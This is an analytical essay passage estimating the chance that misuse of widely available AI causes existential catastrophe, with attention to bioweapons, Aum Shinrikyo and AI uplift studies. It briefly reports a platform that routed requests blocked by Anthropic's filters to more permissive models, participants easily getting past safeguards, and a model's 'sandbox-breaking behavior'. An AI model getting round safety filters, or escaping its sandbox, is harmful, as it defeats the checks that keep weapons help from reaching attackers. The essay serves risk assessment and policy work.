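But mirror life was a favourable case for restraint. Few laboratories could work towards it, and researchers can study mirror molecules for medicines and other uses without making a living organism. In Think Global Health, signatories of a statement against creating mirror life warn that scientists' self-restraint isn't enough. They find it hard to imagine how, if the technology became feasible, anyone could stop a sufficiently motivated person from using it to cause egregious harm.

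Bostrom gives a less encouraging precedent. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear weapons might annihilate them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He adds that the next warning could leave the world only hours or days to respond. A laboratory might publish a result, and a week later a blogger might explain how anyone could use it for mass destruction. Societies adapt best when a danger develops slowly and few people can cause it, and wide access to AI that speeds up research would make both conditions less likely.

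### Simple nuclear weapons and attacks on infrastructure

A nuclear weapon in a large city could kill hundreds of thousands of people, and several could kill millions. Even if an AI explained how to build one, a group would still need scarce material, so information alone is less useful here than in biology. If some discovery removed that obstacle, Nielsen thinks widespread use would be hard to avoid, because fewer than ten nuclear powers can perhaps refrain from using their weapons, but thousands of rogue groups would not.

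Nielsen agrees that easily made nuclear weapons would not directly be an existential risk. The danger is that a state might mistake a small group's attack for an enemy's, or otherwise respond in a way that started a major nuclear war. States would do most of the killing in a war that a small group had triggered. People disagree about whether even such a war could destroy humanity, but Nielsen thinks the immediate deaths, the nuclear winter and the collapse of global infrastructure together could plausibly threaten extinction.

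Attacks on infrastructure such as power grids and water systems need no rare material. Bostrom notes that criminals have already disrupted cities' vital services to extort money. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers autonomous cyberweapons technically feasible in the near term. It also warns that heavy reliance on automated systems could make failures spread more easily and make recovery harder.

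An attack on infrastructure would probably have to cut off electricity, water or food across a large region for weeks or longer to kill a million people. That is conceivable, but engineers would be repairing the damage throughout and unaffected regions could send help, so such an attack is unlikely to end civilisation by itself. It would be far more dangerous during a pandemic, when many engineers would be ill and other regions could spare no help.

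### What survivors could do

The best argument for a low x is that almost any disaster would leave survivors, and they could recover. People would isolate themselves once they understood the danger of a pandemic. Some already live on remote islands or work in places with little outside contact. A disease that killed 99 percent of humanity would leave 80 million people.

Prehistory suggests that far fewer survivors might be enough to rebuild civilisation. By Bostrom's figures, the world's population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, so it was around eight million at the start of that period. A disease that killed 99.9 percent of people would leave roughly that many. Those early people went on to build civilisation from almost nothing, whereas the survivors would have books, tools, domesticated crops and the knowledge that it can be done. If any powerful AI still worked,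 it could also teach them medicine and engineering.

Such numbers don't reassure Nielsen, who expects failed infrastructure and war to kill many of those who survive the disease. Most people today depend on supply chains for food, and very few could live as their ancestors did ten thousand years ago. This is a good reason to expect many more deaths than the disease alone would cause. But a few thousand people living through the collapse in each of several regions might be enough to start again, and the remnants of states would struggle to sustain a war against each other without fuel or factories.

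Repeated attacks are a stronger reason for concern. In the easy nukes story, people who rebuilt civilisation would rediscover glass and electricity, and the old knowledge of how to make the weapons would still be available. Bostrom calls a world permanently vulnerable if no protection is possible and technology doesn't regress. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly worries about cheap weapons that leave society open to attack by small groups indefinitely. Humanity might then survive every catastrophe but never regain its prospects, which would count as an existential catastrophe.

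For a catastrophe with survivors to become existential, the danger would have to outlast every attempt to deal with it. Survivors would know what had nearly killed them and would probably accept precautions that people today would reject, though they might go too far. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a route to totalitarianism in which control gradually expands in response to other AI risks, and a permanent tyranny would also be an existential catastrophe.

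### A range for x

We can't infer from history that x is tiny. Suppose there have been thirty separate wars, famines and epidemics that each killed at least a million people. None was existential, but by a standard statistical rule, thirty such cases show only that the chance of a disaster like these being existential is probably below about 10 percent. The record is also biased, because nobody would be left to record an extinction. And in most of those disasters, nobody was trying to kill everyone.

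Bostrom provides a starting point for a higher estimate. He suggests that if a new technology let an average person kill at least a million people, the number that person could kill might be roughly equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Taken literally, these five equal chances imply a 20 percent chance that the technology would let one person kill everyone.

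That would be a poor estimate of x. Bostrom offers the list to argue that halving the number of would-be destroyers would reduce the risk by much less than half, not to estimate x. The list also describes what a technology could do, and most attempts would fall short of that. And "everyone" gets a fifth of the probability only because it is one of five items. Spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from one million to eight billion deaths gives about a 1 percent chance that more than 90 percent of people die, and about a 20 percent chance that between 15 and 90 percent die. The table uses these two figures for its high case.

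| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a catastrophe kills 15 to 90 percent of people, including deaths from any war or collapse it causes | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Chance that humanity never recovers from a toll of that size | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Chance that a catastrophe kills over 90 percent of people and humanity never recovers | about 0 | 0.05% | 1% |
| **x** | **1 in 10,000** | **1 in 500** | **3 in 100** |

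x equals the first row times the second, plus the third. The high case assumes that humanity never recovers from losing more than 90 percent of its people, which is pessimistic, since such a disaster could leave hundreds of millions alive.

The basis for this range is very weak. The even spread behind the high case is a convention for expressing ignorance, and the other inputs are judgements not based on data. Someone could reasonably go above 3 in 100 if they think mirror bacteria are likely to become easy to make, or below 1 in 10,000 if they think survivors would nearly always recover. Nielsen objects to giving any "probability of doom" because the outcome depends on choices people haven't made yet. This objection also applies to x, because stored food, protected refuges and better plans for restoring power would all lower it.

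The value of x determines how often catastrophes can happen before the existential risk from them reaches the threshold of 1 in 1,000 per century. If x is 3 in 100, the risk stays below the threshold only if catastrophes happen less than about once in 3,000 years. If x is 1 in 500, the limit is one every 200 years. If x is 1 in 10,000, the world could suffer almost ten catastrophes a century, each killing a million people or more, and the existential risk from them would still count as near zero.

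## Estimating how many people would try

How often misuse causes a catastrophe depends first on how many people try to cause one. That depends on N, the number of people with unchecked access to powerful AI, and p, each person's yearly chance of trying to kill at least a million people. Nobody has measured p, but history gives some idea of its size.

### The arithmetic of many hands

Someone who attempts mass killing with probability p in a given year refrains with probability 1 − p. If N people decide independently, the chance that they all refrain is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one attempt is

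1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

The approximation is very close when p is small. The average number of attempts a year is Np, and the average wait for one is 1/(Np) years.

Suppose p is 1 in 10 million. With a thousand people, the average wait is 10,000 years. With a million it is 10 years, and with a billion it is less than four days.

If every attempt caused an existential catastrophe, p would have to be below 1 in 100 billion to keep the risk from a million people with access within the near-zero limit of about 1 in 100,000 a year. No background check could establish that about anyone. But if x were 1 in 500, p could be as high as 1 in 200 million, or higher if some attempts failed.

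Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them. Conscience, self-interest or fear of punishment would stop everyone else. Making this group smaller might not help much. By the formula, a population that makes ten attempts a year on average has a 99.995 percent chance of at least one, and halving p only lowers that to 99.3 percent. Halving p therefore barely helps if a single attempt is enough to end civilisation, but it halves the risk if nearly all attempts fail.

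Such estimates often wrongly treat people's decisions as independent. Thousands of cult members may follow one leader's decision, and a famous attack may inspire imitators. If p is right, this dependence doesn't change the average number of attempts, but they will come in clusters, with longer quiet periods between them. Defences would then have to cope with several attacks at once.

Intentions also last from year to year. Suppose one person in a million has a lasting wish to commit mass killing and a 10 percent chance of acting on it each year. The average p is again 1 in 10 million, but a random group of a million people has a 37 percent chance of including no such person, and that group would stay safe until its members changed.

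### How long would civilisation last?

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same arithmetic to ask why nobody has detected a civilisation on another planet. He suggests that biotechnology may give too many people the means to destroy their civilisation. In his model, E people, groups or states can each end civilisation, and each has a yearly chance P of doing so. The chance that civilisation has ended reaches 1 percent after about 0.01/(EP) years and 50 percent after about 0.7/(EP) years.

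To gauge E, Sotos searched a medical research database for articles on genetic techniques published over eight years. He found more than 1.5 million authors' names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. He accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms, but thinks that a few innovations could quickly raise E to 10,000. If E were 10,000 and P were 1 in 10 million, civilisation would have a 1 percent chance of ending within ten years and a 50 percent chance of ending within 700.

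He also imagines hospitals employing a million people to write custom viruses for cancer patients. Keeping the risk to 1 percent over ten years would require P below 1 in a billion, which he thinks may be impossible, given human nature.

The multiplication is sound, but Sotos assumes his values of P and has no data on how people with such power behave. His P also differs from p because it includes accidents. And E counts only people who can both make and deliver a weapon that ends civilisation. He puts that number at about two today, the leaders of the United States and Russia. So publishing five papers on genetics doesn't put someone in E, and access to an AI wouldn't either unless it supplied everything else they needed.

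Sotos generalised a 2013 model by Cooper, in which ten billion people each have a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of releasing an agent that kills, on average, half the population. Cooper found that extinction, defined as fewer than 4,000 people left, took 8,000 years on average. That is surprisingly long, since ten billion people would make about a thousand attacks in the first year. It is probably because would-be attackers die along with everyone else. A million survivors would make only one attack every ten years, and their population could partly recover in between. But if humanity stayed that small for thousands of years, it would have lost its prospects long before it died out.

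### Weak attackers and strong ones

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked whether the greater biological threat comes from many people with few resources or from a few powerful actors. In their model, power is very unequal, with many weak actors and few strong ones. An attacker has to complete a chain of steps, and the chance of completing each one rises with the attacker's power along an S-shaped curve.

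They found that if an attack happened, a powerful actor would probably be behind it, because nearly all weak actors would fail at some step. With fewer steps, weaker actors quickly become the more likely source. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest step limits people most.

To illustrate the size of this effect with made-up numbers, suppose a thousand weak actors each have a 30 percent chance of completing any given step, and one strong actor has a 90 percent chance. With ten steps, the strong actor is about sixty times as likely to succeed as even one of the thousand weak actors is. With three steps, the weak actors would produce about 27 successes on average, compared with 0.7 for the strong one.

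Sotos's E counts only people who could complete every step, whereas Sandberg and Nelson model who actually does. Neither model provides a measured value for p. Together they suggest that ordinary people's intentions matter little while people must complete many steps themselves, but matter a great deal if AI completes most of them.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, replies that the hardest step is testing how a new organism spreads in realistic conditions. Testing is necessary because spread depends mostly on the people, animals and places the organism meets, so even a superintelligence could not calculate it from the design. Montague estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones, and concludes that only well-resourced actors who mean harm could create a new organism capable of a global catastrophe.

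If Montague is right, billions of people with access could add little to the risk of extinction from new diseases. But he bases his figure on reasoning rather than measurements, and his argument is weaker for smaller catastrophes, because an attacker using a known disease wouldn't need to test whether it can spread. He expects existing vaccines and experience to contain a known disease such as smallpox, but it might still kill a million people first.

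Concentrating on lone attackers may also be a mistake. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes a complaint by Cassidy Nelson, who co-built the risk-chain model, and Rebecca Hersman that AI companies are too preoccupied with the "lone wolf virus terrorist" and pay too little attention to states and terrorist groups. The many-hands formula encourages this focus because it gives everyone the same p and the same means, even though a group with laboratories and scientists adds far more risk than one more person with a laptop.

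### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-known group of this kind is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that began in 1987. Nielsen says it had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them educated Japanese in their twenties and thirties, some with expertise in science and technology. The cult predicted that an apocalypse would come in 1997, starting with a nuclear conflict between the United States and Japan, and that its members would survive as a chosen group. After it failed to win political power in 1990, its top leaders began trying to bring about the apocalypse.

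The cult could afford several weapons programmes at once. It worked on chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium. Nielsen quotes the historian Charles Townshend, who writes that police raids found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people. That is presumably the number of lethal doses, since killing that many people would also have required getting a dose to each of them.

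Aum never came close to doing that. In its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, members punctured bags of liquid sarin with umbrella tips and let it leak onto the train floors. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the attack killed 14 people and severely injured 50. The cult had originally planned to spray the sarin as an aerosol, which could have killed hundreds and possibly thousands. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told the publication that Aum hadn't worked out where or how to release it, a problem AI might have helped solve. Nielsen counts dozens of deaths and thousands of people affected across all of Aum's attempts with chemical and biological weapons.

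A book by Ouagrham-Gormley, summarised on Eukaryote Writes Blog, groups Aum's weapons programme with those of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa, which all achieved little despite enormous spending. Such work depends on skills that exist only in people's heads and on close cooperation between the people working on different phases. Secrecy gets in the way because managers have to take more of their subordinates' results on trust. The blogger hadn't checked this part of the book but was inclined to believe it.

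Aum shows that p is not zero, even among educated people, but how to count it is less clear. Most members knew nothing of the attacks, so a group of 10,000 recruits produced one decision, made by a few leaders. That decision led to several attempts. The leaders also formed their intention only after an election defeat, whereas the formula assumes that p stays the same from year to year.

Nielsen says that many other individuals and groups have wanted to bring about an apocalypse, often because of mental illness, and that most were less competent than Aum. He thinks such intentions are more common than people assume, though he doesn't estimate how common.

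### How often motive and skill meet

Terrorists have very rarely used biological weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* counts 38 biological cases among the more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019 in the Global Terrorism Database. The world population averaged about 5.7 billion over that period, so there was about one biological case a year for every 7.5 billion people, compared with about one terrorist event of any kind a year for every 1.4 million people.

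One explanation is that people who want to kill on a large scale rarely know how. Transformer reports that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concludes that having the skills to use a biological weapon doesn't necessarily make someone want to use one.

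That is true, but the record cannot show that p is as small as the claim requires. If universities awarded 10,000 doctorates every year for 25 years, the holders have had about three million person-years in which to attempt mass killing, and as far as anyone knows, none did. By the statistical rule applied above to wars and epidemics, this shows only that p among them is probably below about 1 in a million a year. People who finish years of training also have careers and colleagues to lose, and wide access to powerful AI would extend similar skills to people who have neither.

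A strong enough motive can also lead someone to acquire the necessary skill. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They use the case to argue that practical know-how is less of a barrier than safety assessments assume. Making a contagious disease may be harder than making an explosive, however.

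Estimating p from past attacks risks another error, because the people who didn't attack mostly lacked the means. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that biological terrorism has been rare and weak mainly because of technological limits, and that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. Amodei also worries that there may be many such people. Manheim thinks most people don't want to commit terrorism and are "busy".

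Both sides can cite the same record. Some people who would release a deadly disease if they could may never have considered it, because they had no hope of making one. But almost anyone can already kill a few people with a car or a knife, and very few do. This suggests that violent intent is rare, and the wish to kill millions of strangers must be rarer still. A large increase in p is therefore possible, but it would have to come from the small minority already willing to kill.

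*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* starts from the frequency of attacks, so it doesn't need to estimate p. It assumes one biological attack a year, which is close to the recorded rate, and that each tenfold increase in the death toll makes an attack about a third as likely. The chance that a given attack kills more than five billion people is then 0.000014. If a tenth of those attacks led to extinction, the yearly risk would be about 1.4 in a million, or roughly 1 in 7,000 a century.

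That would count as near zero. But by the same figures, about seven attacks a year would push the risk over the threshold, and wide access could make attacks more frequent and more deadly. The model also extends a pattern from attacks that mostly killed very few people to one that kills billions, which the paper calls a naive extrapolation.

### What Anthropic has seen

AI companies can observe some of the people who seek help with weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biological cases and six involving conventional weapons.

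In the first biological case, a platform gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. One user asked for help with a grant application for work at a military research institute. The work would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic's filters blocked the request. The platform's developer later arranged for more permissive models to handle requests that Claude would refuse. Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The other three cases concerned poxviruses, venoms and toxins.

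The weapons cases show clearer intent. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. It was also working on a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. A freelance team in Russia built software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose human targets and detonate without human approval. Two other cases involved defence work in China on stopping torpedoes and suppressing air defences, and the last two involved procurement and intelligence gathering.

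None of this gives a value for p. Anthropic doesn't claim that the biologists intended harm, and vaccine research can require some of the same experiments. People also might not know the purpose of their own work. According to Anthropic, the Soviet programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed that their work was basic or defensive. The people building rockets and drones did intend to make weapons, but Anthropic doesn't describe an attempt to kill a million people in any of the eleven cases.

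The cases can't be turned into a rate either. Anthropic says they are the most notable and novel ones it has found and aren't typical of misuse. When it examined 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of people, since one account in the poxvirus case served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic also can't count people who run an open-weight model on their own hardware, as a determined attacker might prefer to do.

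The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026) concludes that there is now clear evidence that some people will try to misuse AI, and warns against dismissing or overreacting to the findings. That conclusion is fair for misuse in general, but mass killing is a much narrower category, and the report contains no clear example of it.

Counting threats or suspicious questions as attempts would also make p too high, because an extortionist can demand money without having a weapon, and someone who asks a chatbot about nerve agents may be curious or writing a novel. But people who seriously intend an attack have good reason to keep quiet, so counting only those who announce their plans would miss some of the most dangerous people.

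### A range for p

Terrorism is the least bad basis for a range. Its total rate, about one event a year for every 1.4 million people, is a rough upper limit, because most terrorists don't try to kill a million people. Counting only groups like Aum gives a low value. If there had been three such groups in fifty years, each making one attempt, p would be about 1 in 100 billion. The table shows what three values of p would mean.

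| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **p, per person and year** | **1 in 100 billion** | **1 in 1 billion** | **1 in 10 million** |
| Comparison with the past | Three attempts by groups like Aum in fifty years | 1 in 700 terrorist events | 1 in 7 terrorist events |
| Average wait if a million people have access | 100,000 years | 1,000 years | 10 years |
| Average wait if a billion people have access | 100 years | 1 year | Under 4 days |

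The middle value is about seven times the recorded rate of biological terrorism. Most of the recorded cases were probably not attempts to kill a million people, which is a reason to go lower. But nearly everyone alive at the time lacked the means, which is a reason to go higher, and this seems more important once AI can supply them. A value closer to the high one makes sense if past terrorists were limited mainly by technology, and one closer to the low one if even most terrorists would refuse to kill on that scale.

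With a billion people and an x of 1 in 500, the risk would stay near zero at the low value of p even if almost half of all attempts caused a catastrophe. For the risk to stay that low at the middle value, no more than 1 attempt in 200 could cause one, and at the high value, no more than 1 in 20,000.

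## Measuring how much AI helps an attacker

The danger from those attempts would depend on u, the chance that one produces a working means. Uplift from AI is a ratio, so calculating u also requires knowing the chance without AI. A tenfold uplift might raise a novice's chance from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, which is still tiny, while a fivefold uplift might raise a skilled team's from 1 in 20 to 1 in 4.

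Nobody can measure u directly. Even making the components of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Researchers therefore rely on substitutes, each of which leaves out much of what an attacker would have to do.

| Method | What researchers measure | What they miss |
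|---|---|---|
| Written test | Whether a model, or a person using one, can answer hard questions | Whether anyone could do the work |
| Planning exercise | How experts grade a written plan | Whether the plan would succeed |
| Laboratory trial | Whether people complete real tasks at the bench | Getting equipment, handling dangerous agents, spreading them |
| Developer's judgement | Whether all the evidence together crosses a danger threshold | How likely an attack is to succeed |

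### Written tests and written plans

The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the non-profit SecureBio, consists of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22 percent on portions of it. Novices using AI scored 28 percent. The latest models scored 55 to 61 percent on their own, about as well as teams of top virologists.

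The novices' score comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy took the written tests, sometimes with several AI models and sometimes with only the internet. Without AI, they scored 5 percent on the virology test. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did programming tasks. Across all eight sets of tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. It multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

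That is a large effect, but the comparison with experts favors the novices, who had ample time while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The benefit also disappeared on one task for which everyone received the key scientific paper. People without AI scored 58 percent on it, and people with AI scored 53 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI would have helped with searching the literature, which the paper made unnecessary. Safeguards made little difference, since about 90 percent of the participants with AI showed no sign of trouble getting past them.

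The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, cautions that the virology test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from beginning to end. The developers used only the questions without images, which left out 172 of the 279 in their version, so their score isn't directly comparable with those above.

Planning exercises come a little closer to an attack. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), most of them at Amazon, describe one in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. People with a little relevant education planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Some had only a search engine, some used AI from the start, and others used it to revise a plan they had written without it. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which group each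 came from. The researchers confirmed a material uplift from AI only for radiological attacks. The grades are specialists' opinions of written plans, and 100 casualties is far below a million deaths.

### The laboratory trial

In 2025 the non-profit Active Site tested whether AI helps novices do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 the internet alone.

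The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The participants had to work out which methods to follow and which materials to pick from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Their five tasks used a harmless virus to model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

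The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Other results slightly favored AI. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and even a reduction in success. They hadn't planned this analysis before the trial, so it is weaker evidence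 than the main measure.

These results make it unlikely that mid-2025 models multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical laboratory task by more than about 2.6. They are compatible with a doubling but very hard to reconcile with a tenfold increase. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few participants did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

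The trial also does not show that such work is beyond novices. Nine people with almost no experience completed the core tasks in two months, and Luca Righetti, a senior author, told Hindustan Times that this should not be dismissed. But the researchers supplied the laboratory, simplified some of the work and let participants do the tasks separately. An attacker would have to find a laboratory and join the steps into one process while handling an agent that could kill him.

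### Why the test scores didn't carry over

In one study, AI multiplied the odds of success on written tasks about fourfold. In another, it made little difference in the laboratory. Progress in AI can't explain the gap, because both studies used many of the same models.

Part of the explanation is that novices don't get as much out of a model as they could. On a molecular biology test, Zhang and colleagues found that AI alone scored 49 percent, but novices using AI scored 25 percent. Novices may not know what to ask, and they struggle to recognise a wrong answer. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose history of weapons programmes stressed skills that aren't written down, told Hindustan Times that users who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

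The models also made serious mistakes. In the DNA task, they often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. They were more useful for growing cells, where step-by-step instructions helped a lot.

Some skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used AI more were no better at growing cells than people who used it less. But the need for such skills may hinder attackers less than experts assume. Hong and colleagues had expected cell growing to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the group without AI managed it.

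Powerful AI would remove some of these obstacles sooner than others. It would make fewer mistakes, and it could detect when a user had asked the wrong question. Poor manual skill would be harder to overcome with on-screen advice, although an AI that watched through a camera could coach the user, and an automated laboratory would need little human skill.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with some training may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. The laboratory trial included no one with such training.

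### What the developers have concluded

AI developers have to choose a model's precautions before anyone has run a trial like this on it. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all increased their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

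- CB-1: the model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.
- CB-2: the model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon with such potential.

In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). It made the CB-1 decision as a precaution, because it says it is difficult to know with full confidence whether a model passes that threshold. Anthropic was much less sure that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 than it had been with earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

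The strongest evidence for concern came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. This suggests that the model can substitute for some specialist knowledge, though there were only six teams and nobody tested their plans.

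Chemists who tested Mythos 5 found that it stated made-up quantities as confidently as those it had looked up. Hindustan Times reports that in Anthropic's tests of earlier models, experts with AI worked faster and wrote better protocols than experts with only the internet, but every protocol contained an error that would have made it fail.

Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July and about Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, in that model's *System Card* (2026). It also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. In October the company filed for a stock market listing. *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the filing as warning of "meaningful assistance" to people seeking such weapons. Companies list many possible dangers in such filings, so the warning adds little to the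 system cards.

Anthropic released another pair of models in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), they share one underlying model, but Fable, the widely available version, blocks most biology research tasks. Organisations have to apply for Mythos. If powerful AI were widely available, the risk would depend on what the model can do without those blocks.

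A verdict of "not CB-2" also depends on the wording of the threshold, which Anthropic changed in 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic calls the change a clarification. But its June statement about well-resourced actors might have been enough to cross a threshold based only on whether the model helped expert teams.

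Outsiders have checked some of this evidence. Active Site, which is not an AI developer, ran the laboratory trial. It registered its main measure in advance and kept the graders from knowing who had used AI. One of the trial's two funders, an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, advised on the design but had no authority over it. For Mythos 5, the consultancy Deloitte ran an outside panel of specialists, and other outside experts graded several exercises. But Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on the thresholds.

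### Could hacking kill a million people?

AI's hacking skills are easier to test than its usefulness for weapons, because researchers can build a realistic target out of software. Help Net Security reports that in Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software flaws. An engineer at Mozilla said the model roughly doubled the previous version's results in scans of Mozilla's Firefox browser.

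The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures how often a model completes all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a computer network. A model that succeeded every time would show that it could take over that kind of network, but not that it could cause the long regional blackout or shortage needed to kill a million people. High scores therefore suggest that damaging attacks are more likely, without showing that u is high for hacking alone.

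### Two mistakes in reading the evidence

The laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, so it doesn't prove that today's AI gives novices no real help, though it is often cited as proof. Four new frontier models with better biological skills appeared in the six months Active Site took to publish the results. Joe Torres, a co-author, says these models seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong sequences. It would also be wrong to assume that laboratory success has risen in line with test scores, since the 2025 results show that the two can differ widely. Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026.

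People also overlook how much an attacker must do after getting good advice. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND, calls getting information from a model "one small step" on a long pathway. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. No published experiment has shown whether AI can help someone make a real disease-causing microbe or keep production going long enough to make a weapon.

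This gap in the evidence could lead us to underestimate how much AI helps an attacker. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that researchers understand the operational side of an attack less well than the laboratory side. AI already handles some kinds of logistics well, so it might help most with work that the tests barely cover.

### Two worked examples

An attempt must pass several stages, and u is the product of the chances of passing each. The table compares a novice with a trained team, each using AI like that tested so far and then powerful AI without safeguards. It leaves out efforts to stop them, such as screening DNA orders, because d accounts for those.

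| Stage | Novice, AI of mid-2025 | Novice, powerful AI | Trained team, AI of 2026 | Trained team, powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the basic laboratory work | 5% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Obtains a laboratory and materials | 10% | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Repeats the work with a dangerous agent | 10% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Turns the result into something that could kill a million people | 5% | 25% | 10% | 30% |
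| **u** | **1 in 40,000** | **1 in 100** | **1 in 200** | **about 1 in 10** |

The novice's 5 percent comes from the laboratory trial, but the other figures are guesses that show how the calculation works. In this example, powerful AI makes the novice 400 times as likely to succeed and the team about 20 times as likely, yet the team's attempts are still ten times as likely to succeed as the novice's. If one attempt in ten came from such a team, teams would produce about half of the working weapons.

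The chances of success at each stage multiply, so modest help at every stage can have a large combined effect. AI that doubled the chance at all four stages would raise u sixteenfold. But that calculation assumes the help at each stage is independent, which may be wrong. Compounding the trial's estimate of 1.42 over three tasks gives about 2.9, whereas Hong and colleagues put the effect on completing all three core tasks at only 1.32. One likely reason is that the same capable people tend to succeed at every task, with or without AI.

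We can't determine the figure for trained teams from history. Even if ten serious attempts by groups with scientists had all failed, we could conclude from the statistical rule used earlier only that u for such groups was probably below about 30 percent. Past groups also worked without AI.

### A range for u

The range below is based on three of the four results. The wait is calculated for one attempt a year, the rate expected from a billion people with access at the middle value of p.

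| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | **1 in 40,000** | **1 in 100** | **1 in 10** |
| Situation it describes | Novices whom AI helps no more than in the 2025 trial | Novices with powerful AI | Trained teams with powerful AI |
| Average wait for a working means | 40,000 years | 100 years | 10 years |

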